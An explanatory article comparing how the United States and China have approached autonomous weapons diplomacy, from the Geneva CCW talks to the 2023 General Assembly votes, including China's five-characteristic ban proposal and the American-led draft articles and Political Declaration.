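# How the United States and China vote on autonomous weapons at the UN General Assembly

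## How autonomous weapons came to a vote at the General Assembly

An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human intervention once someone has activated it. The United Nations General Assembly, where each of the 193 member states has one vote, has voted on a resolution about such weapons every year since 2023. The United States voted in favour in 2023 and 2024, while opposing negotiations on a treaty, and withdrew its support in 2025. China abstained in 2023 and 2024, although it says it would support a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons under certain conditions. Governments had been arguing about these weapons in Geneva for almost ten years before the first vote.

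### What counts as an autonomous weapon

A loitering munition is a drone with a built-in warhead that circles over a chosen area, waits for a target and then dives into it. According to *What are LAWS?*, an explainer by the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, either an operator on the ground or automated sensors on board may locate the target. When the operator locates it, a human has chosen what to attack, but the same aircraft can fit the definition above if its sensors locate the target and it attacks without human approval.

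Delegates in Geneva use the term lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), but they have never agreed on what it covers. UNODA's list of weapons with autonomous functions includes missile defence systems, sentry systems and landmines, which go off without an operator present. None of these requires artificial intelligence. A definition based only on what a weapon does therefore includes equipment that armies have owned for decades.

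*The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*, a chapter by Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin for the Stockholm research institute SIPRI, follows the dispute through 2019. Delegations generally agreed to concentrate on two functions, selecting a target and engaging it. They also agreed that autonomy comes in degrees, with no clear line between a semi-autonomous and a fully autonomous weapon. But they disagreed about which characteristics define such a weapon. India suggested that the ability to learn, or to redefine a mission independently, should be a key characteristic, which Costa Rica and Peru found too restrictive. Russia wanted to discuss future systems with advanced artificial intelligence, not existing ones, and at a late-night session in August 2019 its delegation repeatedly denied that autonomy was a key characteristic at all. A wide definition would extend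 a treaty to weapons that states already have, while a narrow enough one might mean the treaty prohibited nothing that anyone has built.

### The Geneva talks and the consensus rule

International talks on autonomous weapons take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty on weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The treaty has a framework and five protocols on particular weapons, and its parties can add more protocols. The parties took up autonomous weapons in 2013, after Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, had reported on them to the Human Rights Council. France chaired the first informal meeting of experts, over four days in May 2014. In 2016 the parties created a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which first met in 2017.

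The Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) is open to all parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), other states as observers, international organisations and campaign groups. UNODA's official timeline lists five days of meetings in 2017, ten in 2018 and twenty in 2021, the busiest year up to 2023. The GGE can only make recommendations. The parties make the decisions, at a yearly meeting or at a review conference every five years. Since the end of 2023, their instruction to the GGE, quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), has been to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". The last four words leave open whether the instrument would be legally binding.

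Both the GGE and the parties work by consensus, so "a single objecting nation" can block a mandate or a decision, according to the Carnegie Council's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A state rarely has to block the whole text, since it can refuse one phrase until the others drop it. In 2019 the GGE dropped "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its final report at the American delegation's insistence, according to Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin. In 2021 the GGE met for its twenty days but adopted no substantive report.

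The most recent and clearest case is the review conference of November 2026. By that September, Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project with ties to the campaign for a treaty, had counted 70 of the 128 CCW parties as willing to negotiate on the basis of the text before the GGE. At the conference, they could not get the word "negotiate" into the final report. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) reports that Russia held out until "elaborate" replaced it, at about half past three in the morning. Løvold writes for Lex International, which advocates a treaty, and the drafting took place behind closed doors. But the conference's Swiss president, Julien Thoni, confirmed in *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (The New Indian Express, 2026) that some countries had objected to "negotiate" and settled on "elaborate".

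### The eleven guiding principles

All sides still cite one text reached by consensus, the eleven guiding principles. The GGE affirmed ten of them in 2018 and added the eleventh, on human-machine interaction, in 2019. The parties adopted all eleven that November.

Under the principles, international humanitarian law (the law of armed conflict) applies fully to autonomous weapons, and humans remain responsible for decisions to use them, "since accountability cannot be transferred to machines". States developing a new weapon must determine whether international law would prohibit its use, and should consider the risk of terrorists acquiring it.

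The principles did not settle whether existing law is clear enough or whether these weapons need law of their own, and delegations still disagreed about this. Under the eleventh principle, human–machine interaction should ensure compliance with the law, but the principle sets no minimum level of human control and no fixed stage at which a human must exercise it. The GGE affirmed the principles "without prejudice to the result of future discussions". The Arms Control Association reported that the same meeting of parties that endorsed them could not agree to begin a formal process towards a legal instrument.

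The last of the eleven principles, that the CCW "offers an appropriate framework" for the subject, matters most for the later votes in New York. Four years later, Russia's delegate told the General Assembly's disarmament committee that the GGE was "the only and best forum", and that the guiding principles had reaffirmed this. The principles did not go that far, because "an appropriate framework" leaves room for another.

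### Why Austria went to New York

Seventy states made a joint statement on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly in October 2022, after what the Arms Control Association described as more than eight years of inconclusive discussion in Geneva. Austria then prepared a resolution and consulted other governments in Geneva on 20 September 2023. According to Stop Killer Robots (2023), the main campaign coalition for a treaty, the Austrian ambassador argued there that technology was advancing faster than the talks. The draft followed in October. The library record for the United Nations' *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) lists Austria and 26 other states as its authors, including Germany, Mexico, the Philippines and Sierra Leone.

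In a later speech to Asian and Pacific governments, Alexander Kmentt, Austria's ambassador in Geneva, gave two main reasons for taking the issue to the General Assembly. The first is that many states have not joined the CCW, and some that have joined lack the capacity to follow its talks (Kmentt, 2026, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*). Yet he expects autonomous weapons to be relatively cheap and to spread easily, so they will also affect countries that never build them. The second is that the Geneva talks concentrate on humanitarian law and leave out proliferation, the effects on peace and security, human rights law and international criminal law. Kmentt adds that the resolutions let the wider UN membership tell the GGE what it expects.

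He does not mention the veto, perhaps because Austria was still negotiating in Geneva with the states that use it. Campaigners made it central to their argument. In *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), Stop Killer Robots asked for a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". The Assembly comes close to that. It decides by majority, or by two thirds on what the UN Charter calls important questions, so no state can stop a text alone. These rules favoured the treaty's supporters, since more than 100 states regarded a new treaty as necessary and urgent, according to Human Rights Watch (2024).

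Russia answered that the move would undermine the GGE, where, its delegate noted, all the key states doing research and practical work on such weapons take part. The objection has some merit, because a treaty that the main military powers did not help write may not limit their weapons. Supporters of the move reply that the GGE's consensus rule has so far allowed those same powers to block any treaty.

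### The Secretary-General's target of 2026

In July 2023, UN Secretary-General António Guterres recommended in his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace* that states conclude a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons by 2026. According to UNODA's summary, it would prohibit systems that function without human control or oversight and that cannot be used in compliance with humanitarian law, and it would regulate all other autonomous weapons. On 5 October 2023, during the Assembly's disarmament debate, Guterres repeated the call jointly with Mirjana Spoljaric, president of the International Committee of the Red Cross. Global Issues' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023) quotes the two asking leaders to launch negotiations and "to conclude such negotiations by 2026".

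This set a deadline and put the UN's highest official behind a binding result, when the Geneva mandates had not specified whether the result should be binding. Austria and its co-sponsors were more careful. Their draft only recognised the Secretary-General's efforts, in one paragraph of the preamble, and mainly requested a report on the views of states. The CCW parties gave the GGE until 2026 to finish its work. On 21 November 2026 they agreed to continue for two more years, with no commitment to binding rules. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, describes 2026 as the deadline for launching negotiations, which is less than Guterres had asked for, but states missed the deadline on either reading.

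### From draft to resolution

A draft resolution on weapons goes first to the First Committee, which handles disarmament and international security. Every member state has a seat on the committee, so a committee vote is already a vote of the whole membership. In 2023, the committee opened its general debate on 2 October, began thematic discussions in the middle of the month, and took action on drafts between 27 October and 3 November, according to its report, *General and complete disarmament* (United Nations, 2023).

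A delegation submits a draft, the secretariat gives it a number (Austria's was L.56), and other states sign on as sponsors. If nobody asks for a vote, the committee can adopt the draft without one. Any delegation may ask for a recorded vote, which shows how each state voted, and for separate votes on single paragraphs. The United Nations' *First Committee Approves New Resolution on Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2023) lists eleven requests for separate votes on L.56. Seven were for preambular paragraphs, which give a resolution's background and reasons, and four were for operative paragraphs, which request or decide something.

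The committee took up L.56 on the morning of 1 November 2023, according to the verbatim record (United Nations, 2023). Some delegations, including Russia, Iran and the United States, explained their votes beforehand. The committee then voted on the eleven paragraphs one at a time and retained them all. It approved the draft as a whole by 164 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. Other delegations, including Argentina and Egypt, explained their votes afterwards.

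Votes on individual paragraphs let a state object to part of a text without opposing the rest. North Korea voted against two preambular paragraphs and then abstained on the full text. South Africa abstained on one operative paragraph and voted for the full text.

After the committee, the draft goes to the plenary, the full Assembly, for the vote that makes it a resolution. The plenary voted on 22 December 2023, seven weeks after the committee, with 152 in favour, 4 against and 11 abstentions. The number in favour fell from 164 to 152 mostly because ten fewer states voted. Turnout can change even within one sitting. In the committee, 166 states voted on the last paragraph of L.56 and 177 on the whole draft straight afterwards. States can also change their minds between the two stages. A delegation that misses a vote can tell the secretariat how it had intended to vote, as the Gambia did in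 November. The record then carries a note, but the total stays the same. News reports and campaigners often use the committee figure because it comes out first, as Stop Killer Robots did with "161 states" in a 2024 headline.

An abstention does not count towards the majority in either direction. It withholds political support without opposing the draft, and countries can abstain for very different reasons. Iran gave four reasons in 2023: the draft did not clearly define the weapons, it brought human rights into a disarmament text, it referred to an event that had excluded some states, and it extended the GGE beyond the members of the CCW. The tally does not show such reasons, so explanations of vote matter a great deal when a country abstains.

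The resolution received 152 votes, but it does not oblige any state to give up a weapon. Assembly resolutions express the opinion or will of the members. Binding resolutions come from the Security Council (Computer Weekly, 2023). Assembly resolutions do have effects inside the UN, and this one requested a report from the Secretary-General and put autonomous weapons on the next year's agenda. The Assembly can also adopt the text of a treaty by majority vote, though the treaty binds only the states that join it. It adopted the Arms Trade Treaty this way in 2013, and Cuba's delegate was still criticizing that decision in 2023 as "a premature vote".

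### Two questions for Washington and Beijing

A single vote on autonomous weapons can reflect a country's position on two questions, which a comparison of the United States and China has to separate. The first is whether the CCW or the General Assembly should deal with these weapons. Either country can block a decision in the CCW, but neither can in the General Assembly. The second is whether the result should be legally binding.

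A government's preferred forum for discussing autonomous weapons does not determine whether it supports a binding treaty. Russia wanted to keep the subject in the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), and opposed any binding instrument. Argentina voted for Austria's resolution and wanted a binding instrument in the form of a new CCW protocol. The United States also voted in favour in 2023, but in explaining its vote it called the CCW "a uniquely appropriate forum" and said the time was not right to negotiate a treaty. China abstained, but had said it was willing to accept a treaty on its own terms.

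## What the United States and China wanted before the first vote

China first supported a binding protocol on autonomous weapons in 2016, but it later defined the weapons it would ban so narrowly that critics doubted any army would want them. The United States proposed broader prohibitions but did not want them in a treaty.

### China's position from 2016 to 2021

In December 2016 China told a review conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) that it supported a binding protocol on the use of lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS). *The position paper submitted by the Chinese delegation* (2016) gave as a model the CCW's 1995 Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, which bans the use and transfer of lasers designed to blind people permanently, but not their development or production.

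China's working paper for the April 2018 GGE session listed five characteristics of a lethal autonomous weapon. It no longer called for a treaty, as Kania (2018) pointed out in *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation announced its "desire to negotiate and conclude" a protocol banning the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons. When campaigners asked what this covered, the delegation replied that it supported a ban on use, but not on development or production, according to Wareham (2018) in *Report on Activities*. The campaign added China, with an asterisk, to its list of states calling for a ban, which by then had 26 members. France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States rejected new law at the same session, so China was the only permanent member of the Security Council in favour.

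China had not offered to stop building fully autonomous weapons. On the day of the announcement, its air force published details of a competition for fully autonomous drone swarms. Kania took this as a sign that the diplomacy would not keep China from building such weapons.

The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) dealt with military AI as a whole and proposed no ban on any weapon. The ministry wanted weapons to stay under human control and called for efforts to ensure that humans could suspend their operation at any time. It also called for operator training, an accountability system and "tiered and categorized regulation". Much of the paper concerned rivalry between states. The ministry said that major countries should not seek "absolute military advantage", and that governments should not stretch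 the definition of national security or put up barriers in science and technology. It did not name the United States, which was then restricting technology exports to China.

### Unacceptable and acceptable weapons

The ban returned in China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), dated 9 August. China's argument began with the "killing chain", the steps from observing a target to acting against it. A weapon that performs some of these steps autonomously is not necessarily indiscriminate, so a general prohibition could weaken a country's legitimate defence. China therefore proposed dividing autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which states would prohibit, and acceptable ones, which they would regulate. It gave five basic characteristics of an unacceptable weapon, almost word for word those of 2018:

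- **Lethality:** the weapon has "sufficient lethal payload (charge) and means".
- **Autonomy:** there is an "absence of human intervention and control during the entire process" of carrying out a task.
- **Impossibility of termination:** once the weapon has started, "there is no way to terminate the operation".
- **Indiscriminate killing:** the weapon will kill and maim "regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets".
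- **Evolution:** by interacting with its surroundings, the weapon can learn on its own and expand its abilities "in a degree exceeding human expectations".

A weapon would need all five characteristics to fall under the ban China suggested. China wrote that the characteristics should "include but not limited to" these five, which leaves unclear whether a weapon must have them all. But in the next paragraph it suggested that states work towards a legal instrument against systems "with all of the five characteristics", so a weapon with only four would escape the ban. Adding a sixth characteristic to this test would shrink the prohibited class, because a weapon would have to meet that one too.

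For China, an acceptable weapon can be highly autonomous but must always be under human control. This means that people can use it in a secure, credible, reliable and manageable way and suspend it at any time, and that it complies with the principles of distinction, proportionality and precaution. Each government would choose its own measures for such weapons, according to its national situation. China did not repeat its 2018 distinction between use and development, but it again named the blinding-laser protocol as the example to follow.

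### Three test cases

The first case is a ship's missile-defence gun, such as the American Phalanx, which can hit incoming missiles faster than a human gunner could. The crew switches it on and can switch it off. The second case is a loitering munition that searches an area for one type of target, such as tanks, and attacks without asking for approval, while an operator watches over a radio link and can abort the attack. The third case is the same munition after the enemy has jammed that link. The table shows how China's wording applies to each case, assuming that the weapon's software does not change while it operates.

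| China's wording | Missile-defence gun | Munition with abort link | Munition with jammed link |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lethality | Yes, though it fires at missiles | Yes | Yes |
| No human intervention or control throughout | No | No | Arguable |
| No way to terminate | No | No | Yes, unless it has a built-in cut-off |
| Kills regardless of target | No | No | No |
| Evolves beyond expectations | No | No | No |
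| **Unacceptable?** | No | No | No |
| **Humans can suspend it at any time?** | Yes | Yes | No |

The gun and the munition with a working link are clearly acceptable if their crews use them lawfully. Nobody can call back the jammed munition, but the ban does not cover it, because it still looks for tanks and does not learn. Its owner would not need to argue that an operator had control for part of the flight. However, the jammed munition is not acceptable either, because nobody can suspend it.

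China's paper has no rule for a weapon that belongs to neither category. States could write one, such as a requirement that a munition land or destroy itself when it loses contact. Jamming, which can cut that contact, is routine in the war in Ukraine. Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023), in *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, found "many shades of grey" in China's thinking about people and machines, although China has repeatedly supported a ban.

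### Would China's ban prohibit anything?

Many critics think China's proposed ban would prohibit almost nothing that an army could use. Gerald Mako, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026), argues that requiring a weapon to have all five characteristics leaves out a wide range of emerging weapons, many of which China is developing. He found that China kept this requirement unchanged in its contributions to the GGE through 2025. Kania had raised the objection in 2018, arguing that a weapon falls outside the definition if it has a shutdown switch or can tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. A 2011 entry in the Chinese military's own dictionary describes an AI weapon as one that can automatically "pursue, distinguish, and destroy enemy targets", and the ban would not cover such a weapon because it distinguishes its targets.

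Commanders have little use for a weapon that they cannot stop and that might attack their own troops. Kania thought the Chinese military especially unlikely to want one because it prefers centralised control. Humanitarian law also forbids the use of weapons that are indiscriminate by nature. Since that is one of China's five characteristics, any weapon with all five is already unlawful to use, regardless of the other four.

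One reply to the critics draws on the blinding-laser protocol, which China took as its model. States banned those lasers before they came into general use, when they had little to lose by giving them up, and a narrow ban on autonomous weapons might likewise be the one that military powers would sign. It would also give states a binding text to build on. This is a reason to agree on a ban early, but it does not explain why a weapon should have to meet all five conditions to be banned. A lethal machine that nobody can stop would be dangerous even if it never learned anything.

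### The American view that existing law is enough

The United States set out its view most fully in a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, although its delegates had been making the main arguments in Geneva since 2017. It argued that humanitarian law already contains the prohibitions and rules that autonomous weapons need, and that this law imposes duties on states and people, not on machines. In its view, the commander who uses a weapon, not the weapon itself, must decide whether an attack is proportionate. It also argued that nothing in the law forbids a weapon to select and engage targets, and that armed forces have used Phalanx and the Aegis naval defence system for decades without controversy. It warned that new bans could hold back more precise weapons and keep armies dependent on "dumb" ones that endanger more civilians.

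The United States wanted states to do more than restate the law. It wanted them to spell out what the rules require when an operator relies on a machine to find the target, then see whether any gaps remained, and only then judge whether they needed new law. Supporters of a treaty could accept each step and still object that the clarifying has no end date.

The Pentagon's directive on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012, helps explain why American diplomats resisted the phrase "human control". Under the directive, commanders and operators must be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The United States argued that control and judgement are different. An operator who reflexively presses a button to approve each strike controls the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. Conversely, an Air Force system takes over an aircraft when it is about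 to hit the ground, which serves the pilot's intentions better than leaving the pilot in control would. The distinction is real, but it does not settle how much judgement is enough. The United States deliberately left "appropriate" flexible because it thinks the right level varies with the weapon and the situation.

### The draft articles of 2023

In December 2021 the US delegate Josh Dorosin proposed a "non-binding code of conduct", according to NDTV's *US rejects killer robots agreement, proposes code of conduct at UN*. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) reported that the idea "received little support". In 2022 the United States and five allies followed it with a paper on principles and good practices.

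In March 2023 the same six states, Australia, Canada, Japan, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States, tabled *Draft articles on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Poland became the sixth ally to sponsor them that May. Like China, the sponsors separated weapons to prohibit from weapons to regulate. Under their first article, nobody may design an autonomous weapon to:

- target civilians or civilian objects, or spread terror among civilians;
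- carry out attacks that would invariably cause civilian harm out of proportion to the military advantage; or
- carry out attacks for which the commanders and operators would not be responsible.

Any one of these rules a weapon out. States may develop other autonomous weapons only if people can anticipate and control their effects as far as distinction and proportionality require. Developers should test them rigorously, submit them to legal review and consider limits on the types of target, the area and the duration of an attack. The sponsors' examples include mechanisms that make a munition destroy or deactivate itself.

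Further articles cover how the weapons are used. Commanders must intend to strike military objectives, and must not authorise an attack if they expect excessive civilian harm. They must assess which precautions are feasible, such as changing the time or place of the attack, warning civilians or monitoring the weapon. They may rely on the weapon's autonomous functions if they act in good faith and with due diligence. Whether they have done so depends partly on how well the weapon is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is. States should train operators, give them controls they can readily understand, and deploy the weapons only within a system for reporting and investigating possible violations. Commanders may even need to consider using an autonomous weapon if it could reduce the danger to civilians.

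Unlike China's division, these articles can cover a munition whose link is jammed. A commander may launch it after concluding, in good faith and with due diligence, that it will attack only military targets even without the link, and that the expected civilian harm is not excessive. Critics may not find this reassuring, because so much depends on the commander's assessment.

On paper, the American-led list prohibits more than China's, because a single ground is enough to prohibit a weapon. But China wanted its prohibition in a treaty, while the American-led sponsors wrote in Article 7 that their text would "neither create, nor authorize derogation from, any legal obligation". A state that ignored the articles would therefore break the law only if doing so violated an obligation it already had.

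The GGE did not adopt them. Instead, its May 2023 session endorsed four sets of non-binding conclusions on compliance with existing law, according to *The United States Unveils Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use* (2023), a note published for the American Society of International Law. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2023) thought that these conclusions could form the basis for new rules but that states would need more specific ones. The sponsors tabled their articles again in 2024, and Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2024 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2024) lists Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania as additional sponsors.

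### The Political Declaration

Outside the GGE, the United States sought support for a broader set of voluntary rules. It launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy on 16 February 2023, at a summit on military AI in The Hague. The first version had twelve practices, and the November version has ten. Steene and Jenks (2023) discuss each of the ten in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon adviser on autonomous weapons, had helped to develop the declaration.

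The Declaration covers every military use of AI, including payroll software, and does not prohibit any weapon. Its endorsers agree that senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of systems whose failure would have serious consequences. They also agree that armed forces should give each system a well-defined use, test it throughout its life, and make sure their own staff can audit its data and design. Armed forces should also train users not to trust the system too readily, and be able to shut it down if it behaves in unintended ways. Endorsers promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, but each endorser decides how much to disclose, and there is no outside inspection.

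Vice President Kamala Harris announced the Declaration's first 32 endorsers on 1 November 2023, the day the First Committee approved Austria's draft resolution. The number rose to 47 later that month (Vergun, *U.S. endorses responsible AI measures for global militaries*, 2023) and to 54 by the first plenary meeting in March 2024 (Akin Gump, *State Department Hosts Inaugural Plenary Meeting on Responsible Military Use of AI*, 2024). Austria was among the states chosen to chair the working groups, and evidently saw no conflict between the Declaration and a treaty.

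Neither China nor Russia was on the list of endorsers in November 2023. DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI* suggested that this had more to do with who wrote the Declaration than with its content. That is a guess, but a plausible one, because China's 2021 paper had also called for training, risk assessment and the ability to suspend a weapon. At the summit in The Hague, China joined 56 other governments in a general call for responsible military AI, but did not endorse the Declaration, which the United States launched there.

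The Declaration seems to have become less prominent since then. Mako and Aasim Al-Thani's account of the American position in spring 2026, in the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), discusses the Pentagon directive and American statements in the GGE at length but does not mention the Declaration. The omission is weak evidence of the Declaration's standing in 2025 and 2026, and does not mean that the United States or anyone else has withdrawn.

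### The case for non-binding rules

Governments can agree on voluntary rules quickly and revise them as the technology changes. The Declaration gained more than fifty endorsers in little over a year, while the GGE had spent far longer without even agreeing on a definition. Voluntary rules can also cover the details of testing and training, which a treaty might set too early or leave out. Steene and Jenks present the Declaration as a first step, after which endorsers would share what they had learned and build stronger norms.

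Campaigners for a treaty criticized it. An official of Stop Killer Robots called it "the most backwards position seen from any state, in years" and said it was an attempt to undermine work on a treaty. Human Rights Watch had already argued in 2021 that voluntary measures would open the way to the widespread development and use of these weapons. The ICRC (2026) similarly argues that without a timely binding agreement, patterns in how states develop and use autonomous weapons may become hard to reverse. A state that has bought such weapons and trained its forces around them has more to lose from a ban.

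Mako and Al-Thani question whether flexible standards would survive a long war. They cite reports that Israeli operators in Gaza spent about twenty seconds on each target recommended by an AI system called Lavender. Lavender is not an autonomous weapon as the term is used here, because people approved the strikes. But approval that fast looks much like the reflexive button-pressing that the United States does not count as judgement. Neither the draft articles nor the Declaration sets a minimum time for review.

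American delegates reply that fixed standards would handicap forces whose adversaries follow none. This is a serious objection to a treaty that those adversaries refuse to join or secretly break. It also applies to voluntary rules such as the Declaration, which neither China nor Russia had endorsed when the First Committee voted.

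## The votes of 2023 and 2024: American support and Chinese abstention

Austria's 2023 draft, L.56, committed governments to very little. The General Assembly adopted it as resolution 78/241, which asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views on lethal autonomous weapons systems and report back a year later. It also asked him to invite views from international organisations, the Red Cross, campaigners, scientists and industry. The resolution does not call for a treaty or negotiations.

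The United States voted in favour and China abstained, both in the First Committee on 1 November 2023 (164 to 5, with 8 abstentions) and in the plenary on 22 December (152 to 4, with 11 abstentions). Belarus, India, Mali and Russia voted against both times. Niger voted against in November but abstained in December.

### China's votes on the eleven paragraphs

Before it approved L.56, the committee voted separately on eleven of the draft's thirteen paragraphs. The United States voted for all eleven. China voted for one and abstained on the other ten, according to the verbatim record of the UN General Assembly First Committee (2023).

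| Paragraph | Content | China | For–against–abstaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preamble 1 | International law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons systems | Abstained | 148–1–12 |
| Preamble 3 | New military technologies, including AI and autonomy in weapons systems, raise serious concerns | In favour | 151–0–11 |
| Preamble 4 | Autonomous weapons may harm global security, for example through an arms race | Abstained | 149–1–13 |
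| Preamble 6 | A Human Rights Council resolution on new military technologies | Abstained | 148–5–8 |
| Preamble 7 | Conferences in the Netherlands, Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago | Abstained | 147–4–11 |
| Preamble 8 | Contributions of UN bodies, the Red Cross, campaigners and others | Abstained | 152–0–12 |
| Preamble 9 | The Secretary-General's efforts on autonomous weapons | Abstained | 152–0–13 |
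| Operative 1 | Urgent need to address the concerns, in particular through the GGE | Abstained | 154–0–12 |
| Operative 2 | Request for states' views and a report | Abstained | 150–0–16 |
| Operative 3 | Invitation to organisations, scientists and industry | Abstained | 152–3–9 |
| Operative 4 | Place on the next year's agenda | Abstained | 154–3–9 |

China's abstention on the first preambular paragraph looks odd because China agrees that humanitarian law covers these weapons. It told the committee that it welcomed the eleven guiding principles, which include this point, and in 2024 it wrote that humanitarian law is "fully applicable to all weapons systems".

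After the vote, the Chinese delegate, Zhang Junjie, explained the abstentions. He said the CCW was the proper venue and that new discussions in the General Assembly would damage the existing process. He also objected that the draft overlooked the word "lethal" and so confused lethal autonomous weapons systems with autonomous weapons systems, "two different concepts".

These reasons fit most of China's votes. The phrase "autonomous weapons systems" appears without "lethal" in preambular paragraphs 1, 4, 8 and 9 and in operative paragraph 1. The request for a report includes "lethal", so China must have objected to the venue instead. It must also have objected to the venue in the other two operative paragraphs, which supplement the report and bring the subject back to the Assembly. The one paragraph China supported refers to "autonomy in weapons systems", which does not name a class of weapon,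 and makes no request.

China may have seen the Human Rights Council and the conferences, the subjects of the remaining paragraphs, as further rivals to the CCW. Yet one of those conferences was the summit in The Hague, where China had joined the general call for responsible military AI. Human rights law may also explain some of the abstentions, since the first preambular paragraph mentions it too. This is only a guess, because China, unlike Iran, did not openly object to bringing human rights into the text.

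### The American explanation

Before the vote, the American delegate said that the text could be "further refined" but that the United States was pleased to support it, because the Secretary-General's report could contribute to the GGE's work. The United States wanted the report to cover the views of all member states and identify where progress by consensus was possible. It would not support a parallel process, or anything else that undermined the GGE's central role.

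Delegations had put more than fifteen proposals to the GGE in two years, some of them for a treaty. The United States was willing to discuss them all, but said that "the time is not right" to begin negotiating a treaty. It called the draft articles it had submitted with its allies the best way to make progress. It argued that states had to clarify how existing law applied before they could responsibly negotiate anything binding.

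L.56 was easy to reconcile with this position because operative paragraph 1 treats the GGE as the main place for the work, and the paragraph on the Secretary-General's efforts leaves out his call for a treaty by 2026. Even so, Poland, a co-sponsor of the draft articles, abstained on that second paragraph, while the United States voted for it.

The American delegate did not mention the Political Declaration, although it gained its first endorsers that same day. The United States did mention it in its submission for the Secretary-General's 2024 report, calling it "complementary to but independent from" the GGE. That independence may explain the omission in November, since the delegation was arguing that the GGE must remain central and had little reason to draw attention to its own initiative outside it.

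### Similar reasons, different votes

Zhang correctly told the committee that many countries shared China's view of the CCW. The United States, Australia, Japan, Poland and South Korea all described it as the best or most appropriate forum, but they also voted for L.56, so preferring the CCW does not explain an abstention.

Even with the complaint about "lethal" added, China's objections do not fully explain its abstention. Israel made both objections and also abstained, but India made both and voted against. Pakistan is perhaps the most useful comparison. Like China, it wanted the GGE to continue and favoured a new CCW protocol, but it voted for the draft and for every paragraph because it wanted to hear from the wider UN membership.

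The United States seems to have taken the text to mean that the report would be material for the GGE, while China seems to have taken it to mean that the report would start a new discussion in New York. Both readings have some basis, since the Assembly named the GGE as the main channel but also asked for the report "for further discussion by Member States".

Abstaining was also easier to reconcile with China's professed support for a treaty than voting against L.56 alongside Russia, which opposed any binding instrument. China did not give this as a reason, but it would explain why China did not join India in voting against.

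Neither China nor the United States wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2023. In its explanation of vote, China supported negotiating a ban "when the conditions are right", and the United States said in its own that the time was not right. But China wanted states to agree on a definition first and then negotiate a ban, while the United States wanted them to clarify existing law first and had not accepted that a treaty would be needed afterwards.

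China's condition could postpone a treaty indefinitely, because any party, including China, can block agreement on a definition in the GGE. Several states later told the Secretary-General that negotiations could begin without an exact definition. Others noted that states could agree on one while drafting the prohibitions.

### The dispute over the word "lethal"

The word "lethal" could determine whether a treaty covers autonomous weapons that only shoot down unmanned drones, or that disable vehicles without killing the people inside. Israel warned the committee that removing the word would broaden the debate and slow it down. Türkiye complained that the draft used terms other than "lethal autonomous weapons systems", the term states had agreed on by consensus.

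The Secretary-General's 2024 report also includes objections to the word "lethal". Several states argued that the term has no basis in humanitarian law, and that whether a weapon kills depends on how people use it. Force that does not kill can still be unlawful. Costa Rica preferred "autonomous weapons systems" for this reason, and noted that the International Committee of the Red Cross also ties lethality to a weapon's use. The Secretary-General kept "lethal" because the Assembly had used it in its request, without taking a side.

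China's submission contains its fullest defence of the word "lethality". China argued that without it, the discussion would depart from the original purpose of humanitarian arms control and stall further. This worry about scope is reasonable, because a treaty on every autonomous weapon would affect more of armies' equipment and would probably be harder to agree on.

But China's preferred model for a treaty, the Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, weakens the argument. States banned those lasers because they blind people, whether or not they kill anyone. A treaty on autonomous weapons that followed this example would not need the word "lethal". Zhang left the word out, at least in the UN's English translation, when he said China would support a ban on "fully autonomous weapons systems".

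The United States did not raise the issue in its explanation of vote. The Pentagon's directive defines an "autonomous weapon system", and the American-led draft articles use the same term, so the wording of L.56 was already close to American usage.

### What the two governments told the Secretary-General

The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs invited submissions on 1 February 2024. By August, Stop Killer Robots (2024) had counted 91 replies, 58 of them from states or groups of states. China sent one in May, although it had abstained on the paragraph requesting them.

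The Secretary-General summarised the states' replies without attributing them, but some of the views are easy to trace. One is that nobody should use these weapons to seek "absolute military superiority and hegemony", a phrase from China's submission. Another, which the United States had long argued, is that a single standard of human control would be inappropriate.

The two governments held similar views on the choice of forum. China warned that a "hasty attempt to start over again" elsewhere could widen differences between countries and reverse what they had already agreed. The United States warned of fragmentation, but it objected specifically to efforts that left out interested states or did not operate by consensus. Its position therefore allowed for a meeting in New York that was open to everyone and made no decisions.

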